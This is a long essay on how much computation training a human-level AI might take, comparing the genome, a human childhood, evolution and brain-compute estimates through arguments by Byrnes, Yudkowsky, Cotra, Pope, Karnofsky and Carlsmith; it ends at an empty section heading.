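The small size of the genome is also the main argument against the idea that babies are born already trained. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Recording only whether each synapse in a brain is strong or weak would take at least 10^14 bits, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Real synapses have more than two possible strengths, and the genome also has to encode the rest of the body.

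Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses this argument against people who treat evolution as the human version of pretraining. It puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, apparently by counting a whole byte for each base pair, but the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast a network learns, and a loss function is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. In this view, the brain does the equivalent of setting the parameters during life, as it forms its connections. Patel says that Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, argued that the loss functions were the more important discovery.

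Byrnes has a similar picture of the brain. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI), he describes one system, centred on the neocortex, that runs a general learning algorithm, and another that calculates the rewards it learns from. The genome has to specify both systems, but not what the first one will learn.

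Karpathy largely agreed when Patel put the argument about capacity to him. He said that DNA obviously doesn't store the brain's parameters, that there must be some "miraculous compression", and that the genome encodes learning algorithms that take over later. This retreats considerably from the suggestion that a newborn's parameters come ready trained. But Karpathy still defended the comparison with pretraining, because he thinks pretraining does two separate things. It gives a model a lot of knowledge, and it develops internal circuits for recognising patterns and solving problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, because they are the part that resembles what evolution supplied.

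### How much experience a short program can save

The genome is too small to set every synapse independently, but it could still encode a great deal of useful structure, because one short rule can determine a huge number of connections. Suppose a network has to detect a small pattern anywhere in an image of a million pixels. If it has a separate nine-parameter detector at each position, it must learn nine million parameters, and it needs examples of the pattern in every position. A programmer can instead make it use the same nine parameters everywhere. That takes a line or two of code, and an example in any position then improves detection in all of them. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, work this way.

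The genome's 6 billion bits are six times the storage that Turing guessed a thinking machine would need, although much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Spread over a childhood of a billion seconds, 6 billion bits is six bits per second. The senses deliver far more than that, but a learner whose only feedback was success or failure once a second would receive at most one bit per second. Even a modest amount of useful information in the genome about how to learn could therefore replace a lot of trial and error.

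The size of a program also doesn't show how hard it is to find. A random ten-character password takes up ten bytes, but guessing it may take more than 10^19 attempts. Evolution's contribution could fit on little more than a compact disc and still have taken 10^41 FLOP to discover. So Patel's argument is a good reason to think people learn most of what they know after birth, but it can't show that a developer needs only a childhood's worth of computation. That depends on whether developers can get an equally good learning algorithm without a search as large as evolution's.

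### Whether developers have to repeat the search

Byrnes and Quintin Pope, another writer on AI safety, think evolution is the wrong comparison for training a machine. If gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, corresponds to natural selection, a developer might need something like the amount of compute in the evolution anchor. The lifetime anchor is more relevant if gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime.

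Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that programmers write for training and running a model. In this analogy, learning within a lifetime corresponds to running the training, an adult's way of thinking to the trained model, and engineers to evolution. He points out that the Wright brothers studied soaring birds rather than breeding generations of flying machines. People wrote the learning algorithms that AI uses, including the complicated one behind AlphaStar, and automated searches have mostly adjusted a few settings.

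He also explains why this should continue. Automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier, for example, runs thousands of times a second and has to capture a great many details about what trucks look like. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If testing each candidate took 10^24 FLOP, a blind search through a million of them would take 10^30 FLOP. Engineers can avoid most of that computation by understanding what they are doing and trying ideas on a small scale first.

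Byrnes assumes here that the brain's learning algorithm is simple enough for people to work out. If it relies on thousands of specific innate adjustments, engineers may find it much harder to replace evolution. He argues that evolution's slowness doesn't prove the problem is hard, because evolution faced an obstacle that AI programmers don't. A brain capable of advanced thought is of limited use without a culture full of ideas to learn from, and early humans had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening.

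*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is about whether AI abilities will suddenly jump, but its argument also bears on how much compute training takes. Each animal learns throughout its life, while natural selection makes only one small change to the genes each generation. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation, for each step that evolution takes. Before culture, almost all of that learning was lost when the animal died. He calculates that if culture passes on even one part in 10,000 of it, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

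A sensible developer would not spend computation the way evolution did. Pope notes that the best way known to use a given budget is to train one large model, instead of splitting the budget among millions of small ones and deleting each after its turn. Developers do experiment beforehand, but they can do so with much less computation. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 language model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computation as the final run. If he is right, the tuning and the final run together used less than twice the computation of the final run alone, though this leaves out decades of earlier research that produced the methods OpenAI started from.

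Pretraining doesn't correspond perfectly to lifetime learning either, because it also produces a kind of learning algorithm. Language models can pick up a new task from examples in their input, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Amodei told Patel that GPT-2, a model from 2019, could continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough version of linear regression, although nobody had trained it for that. Byrnes thought GPT-3's version of this ability wasn't the right type of learning to be sufficient for AGI. Amodei now says that models are very good at learning within a context of a million tokens. So gradient descent can do part of the work that Byrnes assigned to engineers and Karpathy to evolution. This can begin with less computation than a single childhood, as it did in GPT-2.

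If pretraining mainly makes up for what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should learn new skills about as quickly as an educated adult. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel objects that this doesn't happen. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay large numbers of experts to produce examples and exercises for each additional skill. Amodei answers that companies want enough variety for the model to generalise to skills the data doesn't cover, as happened when pretraining moved from narrow collections of text to the whole internet. If that works, the extra data is a one-time expense, much like pretraining itself. Otherwise, people have inherited a way of learning that pretraining fails to reproduce, and more computation with the same methods may not supply it.

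## The view that the algorithm decides the cost

If people inherit a way of learning that pretraining doesn't reproduce, the computation needed to train an AI depends mostly on whether researchers find that method or one as good. Byrnes and Yudkowsky both take this view, but they disagree about whether a childhood is a useful benchmark. Byrnes thinks a childhood is the right comparison for a machine that learns as a brain does, and that such a machine may well need less than 10^24 FLOP. Yudkowsky thinks biological quantities are almost useless for estimating how much computation AI needs, because brains and machines use computation so differently.

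### Byrnes's four assumptions

Byrnes's argument in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* is conditional on four assumptions:

- Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", which is a learning algorithm together with a procedure for using what it learns.
- This algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and not just a network with a new layout. It might, for example, explain what it observes by guessing at small programs that could have produced it.
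- People could understand the algorithm, but nobody yet knows how it works.
- Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI, and nobody will have built one by another route before then.

In a reply to a reader, Byrnes said that if people couldn't understand the algorithm, developers might need an automated search through a huge number of very complicated candidates. The search might find an algorithm quite unlike the brain's, so its computing requirements would be much less certain. A forecaster who expects that kind of search has little reason to use a childhood as the estimate.

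Byrnes (2025) gave some reasons for the assumptions four years later, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He described the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. He thinks a correct and complete theory would let somebody build a simulation that could see, talk and found companies, but the existing simulations are toys. He also points out that people invented farming, science and rockets with the same unmodified brain design, and that its algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. An algorithm that simple can still be very hard for people to find.

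Byrnes also uses his assumption of a fundamentally different algorithm to answer Cotra's doubts about data, which she based on trends for neural networks. He cites measurements from 2020 in which transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved with computation along different curves. These measurements show that the trend depends on the algorithm, but a new algorithm could also be worse. Byrnes expects a better one because he assumes it is the brain's algorithm.

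### Counting inefficiency twice

Cotra's thousandfold allowance relied partly on her comparisons of human technology with nature, which suggested a smaller penalty for the brain's operations per second than for the total computation of a lifetime. Byrnes points out that if a machine runs the brain's algorithm on similar data, it needs the same number of seconds of experience. Any penalty on operations per second therefore applies equally to the total, so a forecaster can't use different penalties for the two.

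He goes on to reject both penalties, using electricity as an example. The supercomputers he looked at performed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP for each joule of energy. To match a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, such a machine would need:

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ (5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule) = 2 × 10^5 joules per second, or 200 kilowatts

Byrnes puts the electricity bill for the 200-kilowatt machine at about $20 an hour. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the machine is 10,000 times less efficient. The 200 kilowatts already reflect how inefficient the chips are, so it would be a mistake to raise the estimate to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human artifacts are generally a thousand times less efficient than biological ones. Byrnes thinks Cotra made the same mistake with training. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into FLOP, and Cotra priced those FLOP at what they cost on real computers.

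A commenter objected that 200 kilowatts was about a thousand times too high. Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform more than 10^15 simple operations per second at its peak on 250 watts, about twelve times the power a brain uses. Byrnes agreed that the lower figure was closer to what people should expect and added a note to his text. The correction doesn't affect his reasoning, since adding a general penalty to 250 watts would also be double counting.

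Byrnes's argument removes the penalty for hardware, but Cotra was also worried about software. The conversion into FLOP estimates the computation needed to do the brain's work by the brain's method. If developers have a worse method, they will need more operations than the estimate includes. Byrnes can ignore this because he assumes that developers have the brain's algorithm. For a language model trained in the usual way, an allowance for inferior learning is not double counting, although the kidney and solar panel comparisons are still a poor way to choose its size.

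### Running an algorithm without simulating neurons

Byrnes thinks the multiplier should be much less than one once programmers have had a few years to make the algorithm efficient. The multiplier is one by definition for a computer that simulates neurons running the brain's algorithm, and it should be lower for a computer that runs the algorithm directly. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it did so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

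His neural example is a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm. A simple one might have 30 neurons that send a wave of activity around a loop forever. A programmer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or write one line:

y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is time, ω sets how fast the wave repeats and φ sets where it starts. Byrnes doesn't estimate how much compute this saves, but a rough calculation is possible. The brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, so at 10^15 FLOP/s each accounts for about 10^4 FLOP/s, and 30 of them for 3 × 10^5. If calculating a sine takes about 20 operations and the program does it a hundred times a second, the direct version uses 2,000 FLOP/s, or 1/150 as much. If the same reduction applied across the whole brain, a childhood would take less than 10^22 FLOP.

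There's no good reason to expect such a large saving everywhere. This circuit is an unusually easy case because a short formula describes everything it does. A program would still have to store and update the words a person knows and the faces they recognise, which no short formula can list. Byrnes has a more general reason to expect some saving. Chips perform one step after another perhaps ten million times faster than brains do, so programmers can use methods that no brain could. But nobody can tell how much these methods would help with learning without knowing the algorithm.

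### Ten million dollars and thirty years

Byrnes concluded that training such a model from scratch could plausibly cost less than $10 million, by which he meant a probability above about 25 per cent. Cotra estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes's figure therefore doesn't require a multiplier below one, but the multiplier can't be far above one. He also thought researchers could plausibly turn the algorithm into industrial training systems less than ten years after understanding it.

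He also thinks 30 years of experience is far more than necessary. The most capable 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and they didn't spend all of those 15 years learning efficiently. By the usual accounting, 15 years is about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If a machine could also skip two thirds of the hours, the total would fall to 1.6 × 10^23. Byrnes expected the whole adjustment to be less than a factor of ten. It's hard to say which hours a machine could skip, because even sleep seems to help people remember what they have learned.

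A small compute total isn't much use if the training takes decades. AlphaStar's training used 10^23 FLOP over 14 days, so the same hardware could perform 10^24 FLOP in 140 days. The model would process about 80 seconds of experience every second. This works only if developers can divide the work among many chips as easily as they could for AlphaStar.

Communication could prevent that. AI Impacts estimated how many signals the brain's neurons send each other, and the supercomputers of 2015 fell somewhat short of handling that traffic in real time. Byrnes argued that this comparison was too pessimistic because most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay within one chip. He calculated that the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the brain's total, though he warned that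 he was no expert on parallel computing.

Another way to save time is to run many copies of the model and combine what they learn. A commenter on *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, had trained in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at a moderate speed. Byrnes imagined making ten copies of a model that has developed as far as an eight-year-old. Each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether developers could then merge the copies into a single model that is no worse than if it had done all ten activities in turn.

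Byrnes expected people who work on neural networks to say that they split up learning and merge the results all the time. He counted that as some evidence, but he had assumed a different kind of algorithm. He also imagined a biologist calling the idea absurd because brains never evolved to merge. A commenter replied that animals couldn't split or merge themselves whatever algorithm their brains used, so the biologist's point isn't evidence about the algorithm, which seems right. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about merging lessons from unrelated subjects, though he thought some lessons must come in order, as people have to learn multiplication before exponentiation. He couldn't say whether merging would reduce 30 years to 15, five or two.

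Merging saves time but not computation, however well it works. Ten copies learning for an hour use as much computation as one copy learning for ten hours, and they need more to learn the same amount if they duplicate each other's discoveries. The commenter also mentioned an image classifier that needed 3,000 consecutive training steps instead of 117,000 when it used its entire dataset at each step, but each of those steps involves far more computation. Parallel experience could make a 30-year curriculum practical, but it is no reason to lower the 10^24 figure.

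### How Byrnes's view has changed

Byrnes's more recent figures are lower. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guessed that a single consumer gaming graphics card, or something like it, could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He expected the training to take a thousand times less computation than developers were using for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the training total for PaLM, a 2022 model, is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

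A graphics card that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s could perform these 2.5 × 10^21 operations in about 290 days. Spread over a billion seconds of experience, they average 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 400 times below the usual estimate for the brain and below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes is therefore guessing that much less compute than a childhood's would be enough. He says the guess depends largely on his opinions about exactly what the brain computes, and nobody can test it without the algorithm.

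By early 2026 he had conceded some points about language models but none about the brain. In the podcast *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he said he should never have predicted that language models would "plateau", because the word suggests they stop improving at everything, and even chess programs keep getting better at chess. He said the models can probably do more than he would have guessed beforehand. But he still expects another kind of AI to overtake them, and he thinks they struggle more the further a task is from anything in their training data.

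### Yudkowsky's three unknowns

Yudkowsky agrees with Byrnes that a good enough algorithm could match a person with less computation than a brain uses, but he disagrees that the brain's total is a useful place to start. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents his objection as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy.

He argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation it takes to build one with that knowledge. He doesn't use symbols, but his condition amounts to this:

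H(t) ≥ C(K(t))

Forecasters can extend a graph of the computation available to researchers over time. They have no comparable graph of what researchers will know, and they know almost nothing about how much computation researchers will need given that knowledge. Measuring the brain doesn't provide this missing information, because evolution built the brain by methods quite unlike an engineer's.

Moravec's forecast is his main example. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not been developed. Yudkowsky's Moravec points out that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would have moved the date by only seven years, so more careful work on the retina would not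 have made the prediction correct. Moravec had forecast H very well but assumed that C would be about equal to the speed of a brain.

Yudkowsky thinks it is hindsight to say that Moravec simply forgot about the computation needed for training. In 1988, people wrote a chess program and then ran it, and they couldn't train neural networks more than a few layers deep. Even in 2007, the winning entry at that stage of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models. Nobody knew how to get a better result by putting the same computation into one large model. With what people knew in 2007, a lot of extra computation would have been of little use, and Moravec could not have learned from studying the brain when that would change.

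Holden Karnofsky, defending Cotra's report, thought Moravec had done fairly well. Few people in 1988 expected such a technology within decades, and Moravec's range of 2010 to 2020, allowing for a thousandfold error, looks good to anyone who expects the technology by the middle of this century. This makes the brain comparison more credible as a rough guide to timing, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Moravec got the hardware almost exactly right and still had no way to predict the rest.

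### The comparison with twenty watts

Yudkowsky's shortest argument against biological estimates is about electricity. A brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. People see that this is silly because they know something about how neurons and chips use energy. They know much less about how a brain and a future AI would use computation, so a prediction based on the brain's computation looks more reasonable. Yudkowsky thinks it would look just as silly if they knew the details.

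Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if its abilities resembled an insect's when it used about as much power as an insect, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation is a better measure, because extra power would mainly be useful for doing more computation. This is a good answer to the charge that FLOP and watts are equally arbitrary. Developers have found that neural networks improve along a fairly predictable curve as computation increases, but they can't infer from this where a brain would fall on the curve, or whether it belongs on it.

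Yudkowsky is nevertheless confident that a mind needs less computation than the brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than 100 consecutive steps. A chip can do billions of steps one after another. It can imitate a thousand simultaneous operations by doing them in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't always do a thousand consecutive operations at once. Transistors are also more precise than synapses, so a brain needs extra machinery for exact calculations.

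He adds that brains use about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel, comes close to the limit, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine it. He infers that evolution can't have refined general intelligence, which is much newer, nearly as well. This is weak evidence about FLOP, because pumping ions through a membrane wastes energy whether or not the resulting signal was necessary, and a wasteful cell could still be running an excellent learning algorithm. Yudkowsky's own example of the 20 watts is a reason not to infer computation from energy use. The argument about consecutive steps is better, although it doesn't establish how much of what a child's brain does could be done with less computation on a chip.

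### Between evolution and one brain

Yudkowsky suggests that readers who insist on using biology take two figures and watch the computation needed for advanced AI move from the higher towards the lower. The higher is the computation of evolution, which he puts at about 10^43 operations, and the lower is that of one brain. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had no plan that needed less computation than an enormous evolutionary tournament among programs. By 2021, researchers had gradient descent, which he thought had brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude closer to a single brain. That would reduce it from 10^43 to 10^33 operations, still nine orders of magnitude more than a childhood.

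Yudkowsky expects the compute required to keep falling because knowledge accumulates and researchers have every incentive to look for more efficient methods. An estimate based on today's best method is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. But he doesn't think anyone can say when the next large drop will come, and he calls the suggestion a clever argument for people who won't give up biology. He would rather imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. At roughly 10^8 operations per second, such a computer would take more than 300 million years to perform 10^24 operations, so he clearly doesn't regard a childhood's worth of compute as a minimum.

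Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that Cotra's framework already worked like this, since it puts most of its probability between the compute of a human lifetime and that of evolution, and the requirement falls over time. He thought her model made it fall too slowly, because major ideas turn up about once a decade and a rate based on ordinary progress leaves them out. He proposed changing the numbers and keeping the framework.

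Yudkowsky doubts that faster progress in the formula would be enough. If the requirement had halved every two or three years since 2006, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient by 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have been able to reproduce the best results of 2021 with 50 times the computation. He finds this absurd, since in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers. His example is persuasive where an old method can't produce the result with any amount of computation, because no multiplier can describe that improvement. It is less persuasive for gradual improvements to a method that already works.

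A commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gave a different reason for starting with hardware. Available computation had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so hardware probably explained more of the progress. Cheap computation also leads to new knowledge, because researchers can run more experiments and become interested in algorithms that only work at a large scale. In the formula above, K therefore depends partly on H. Yudkowsky is right that a graph of hardware isn't enough to predict when AI will arrive, but it may be a better guide to the growth of knowledge than he allows.

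### Soft upper bounds

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra didn't make, namely that the first transformative model would be a huge neural network trained with 2020 methods. She estimated when that approach would become affordable, and reasoned that by then somebody would probably have used it or something cheaper. Her estimate would then be a soft upper bound, meaning that the real cost could exceed it but probably won't. Kokotajlo also treated her figures for networks with a long or even a medium wait for feedback as soft upper bounds.

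An upper bound of this kind depends on having a method that works, and Yudkowsky thought this one probably wouldn't. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of 2021, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that architecture, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender.

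Karnofsky's guess has held up better so far. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reports that scaling has mostly continued to work as expected and that AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours. This isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's guess, because developers also changed how they trained and used the models.

Yudkowsky's position also has a weakness, which he raises himself. His imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how he can call an estimate predictably too high and also deny that it is an upper bound. He admits that the objection is partly fair and separates the two claims. He thinks the biological estimate is very weak evidence about timing, and he has his own reasons for expecting AI earlier than Cotra did.

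The idea of a soft upper bound supports Cotra's higher anchors much more than it supports the lifetime anchor. Developers know roughly how to train a very large network and could at least attempt an evolutionary search, but they don't know a method that would produce an adult mind with 10^24 FLOP.

### Whether the new method has arrived

Alexander reviewed the dispute in 2026 and found that the kind of paradigm change he understood Yudkowsky to have predicted had not occurred. The largest change since Cotra's report was test-time compute, in which a model does much more computation before it answers, usually by writing out a long line of reasoning. Around 2024, this sharply increased the length of the tasks that models could complete. Alexander thought the change was interesting but not enough to overturn Cotra's approach.

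Test-time compute could reasonably be counted as a smaller version of what Yudkowsky described. He said that even a modest change within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculation if it saved enough computation, and test-time compute lets developers improve results without a proportionally larger training run. But each answer takes more computation, and the models that use it still depend on very large training runs. Byrnes's argument requires a different kind of learner, and researchers have not replaced neural networks with one.

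Yudkowsky gets more credit for his timeline than for his view that algorithms matter more than computation. Cotra's forecast, as Scott Alexander summarised it on Astral Codex Ten, gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. Yudkowsky expected it sooner because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would find a better method before it did. Alexander thinks deep learning did succeed quickly and calls the reasoning "basically on the mark", though that judgement is provisional because nobody has yet built transformative AI. The prediction gives little support to Yudkowsky's view of algorithms, because rapid progress with existing methods was one of the two ways it could come true.

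### The cost of finding the algorithm

A childhood also leaves out the compute needed to discover a learning algorithm, because a baby is born with one and developers have to find theirs. Forecasters can consistently compare one childhood with a machine's final training run alone. If they want to estimate compute for the whole project, they should add the compute used in experiments.

Like Pope, Byrnes expects the experiments to be fairly cheap. He thinks developers might need only one or two full-length training runs, plus many small studies, and that a partly trained model may be worth keeping if something goes wrong.

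The search for a good learning algorithm takes less compute if small experiments can reveal which ideas work. Suppose that researchers can recognise a good idea in a model with a thousandth of the brain's speed after a month of experience. Each test takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so they can run nearly 400,000 tests with the compute of one childhood. If the advantage appears only in a full-sized model after three years of experience, each test takes 10^23 FLOP, and a thousand tests take as much compute as a hundred childhoods. Finding an algorithm that works only after years of varied experience would therefore take a lot of compute, even if using it took little.

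Researchers' thinking is also part of the computation needed to discover the algorithm. Ten thousand people who work on the problem for 30 years perform about 10^28 FLOP with their brains by the usual accounting, which equals ten thousand childhoods. That computation doesn't happen in a data centre, so a forecast of training compute should leave it out. But it belongs in any comparison with evolution, because almost all of the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate for evolution went into discovery.

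Byrnes acknowledges that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the brain's algorithm without success. He responds to the objection that someone would have found it if it existed by arguing that simple ideas can take a long time to discover. People could have put wheels on suitcases years before anyone did. Mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof might turn out to be elegant. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when there is so much money to be made. In 2025 he guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. He also guessed that once the new approach did anything impressive, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years to take it beyond human ability.

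If Byrnes is right, a childhood could be an accurate or even generous estimate of training compute and still be useless for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. In his view, the compute has been affordable for years, but researchers still lack the right algorithm. AI systems might find it sooner by doing the research themselves, and the search would then become a computing cost. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the new method on their own. He expects them to help researchers much as search engines and programming tools already do.

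## How much computation a growing brain performs

Any estimate of the total computation in a childhood depends on a view of what the brain computes, as does Byrnes's guess that a graphics card could train a human-level AI. Most forecasters who used 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain took the figure from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the brain's computation.

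Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. This differs from asking how many the brain performs, since neurons don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. He compares it to asking how many bricks it would take to replace a steel bridge, which has an answer even though the steel bridge contains no bricks. Strictly, the lifetime anchor is the computation an adequate substitute for a brain would use if it ran throughout a childhood.

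### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith relies most on counting the brain's signals. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, where it makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

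In the simplest model, a spike adds one number to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike in case details matter, such as how the effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds. That gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for them to do it all the time. Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he estimated that the cortex averages 0.16. Electrodes may miss neurons that rarely fire, so recordings can make the average look too high. Carlsmith thinks an average of 10, which would raise the top of his range tenfold, is possible but unlikely.

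A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has only about 10^11 neurons, but a simulation may need to update each one hundreds or thousands of times a second, even when the neuron is silent. Simulating the whole brain with the simple units used in artificial networks, updated 100 times a second, takes 10^13 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's default is a model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns and takes about 10^15 FLOP/s. He thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is more detailed than necessary, so he treats 10^17 as a high estimate here too.

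Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which leaves the overall range unchanged. Brains also use slower chemical signals that spread among groups of cells, and some glia, which are non-neuronal cells, seem to process information. He guesses that these mechanisms add little, partly because they are mostly slower or less precise than spikes and partly because glia use much less energy than neurons.

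The main weakness of this method is that nobody knows which details matter. If a simulation had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. But the method can give far too high a figure. Carlsmith imagines applying it to the V100, an Nvidia chip, without knowing how the chip works. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less.

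A complete simulation of a simple animal would help settle which details are necessary. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations, though lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

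Carlsmith's range would be far too low if each neuron performs as much computation as a large artificial network. David Beniaguev and colleagues tested how large a network it takes to predict the behaviour of one neuron from the cortex. They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of the cell, then trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the nearest millisecond. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each.

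Carlsmith calculates that this network does about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity. That comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. At that rate, a 32-year childhood would take 2 × 10^30 FLOP, two million times the usual figure.

Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, whose effect depends on the voltage of the cell around it. When the researchers removed its currents from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to match the model's responses. This is good evidence that NMDA receptors make a neuron's responses harder to predict. It doesn't show that the brain needs all that complexity to think, or that a simulation must reproduce every spike to the millisecond.

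There are other reasons to treat 2 × 10^21 as a high estimate. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might do the same job. Their network also imitated a model of a neuron rather than a living one, although a living neuron could be more complicated. And predicting a system can take more computation than the system could usefully perform. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which can't do the work of the supercomputer that predicts it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

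Dario Amodei, another adviser, gave an argument for a lower figure based on the shape of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. At one FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, this takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each do this with 100 inputs, and the neuron then does the same with their ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, which limits how much computation the branches can add.

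This argument is weaker if a simulation does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 1,000 synapses receive about one spike per millisecond in total, so adding the inputs takes very little computation. Updating 100 dendritic branches every millisecond could then increase the computation a hundredfold or more. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

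### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Another method starts with a program that does the same job as part of the brain and scales up its computation to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina is the best-known example. Carlsmith rescaled Moravec's billion calculations per second by mass, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use, and got between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain, depending on which measure he used.

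Moravec left out much of what the retina does, such as adapting to changes in brightness, anticipating where a moving object will be, and suppressing vision while the eyes jump. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output spikes would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher figure, because the researchers weren't trying to find the smallest networks that would work.

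Carlsmith also considers programs that recognise objects in photographs. One with roughly human accuracy on a standard test of 1,000 categories takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s for ten images a second. The whole brain would need 10^13 FLOP/s if that were a thousandth of its work, or 10^16 if it were a millionth. Nobody knows the right fraction, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, for example, the same neurons respond to what the animal sees and to how it moves. Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

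### Limits from energy and communication

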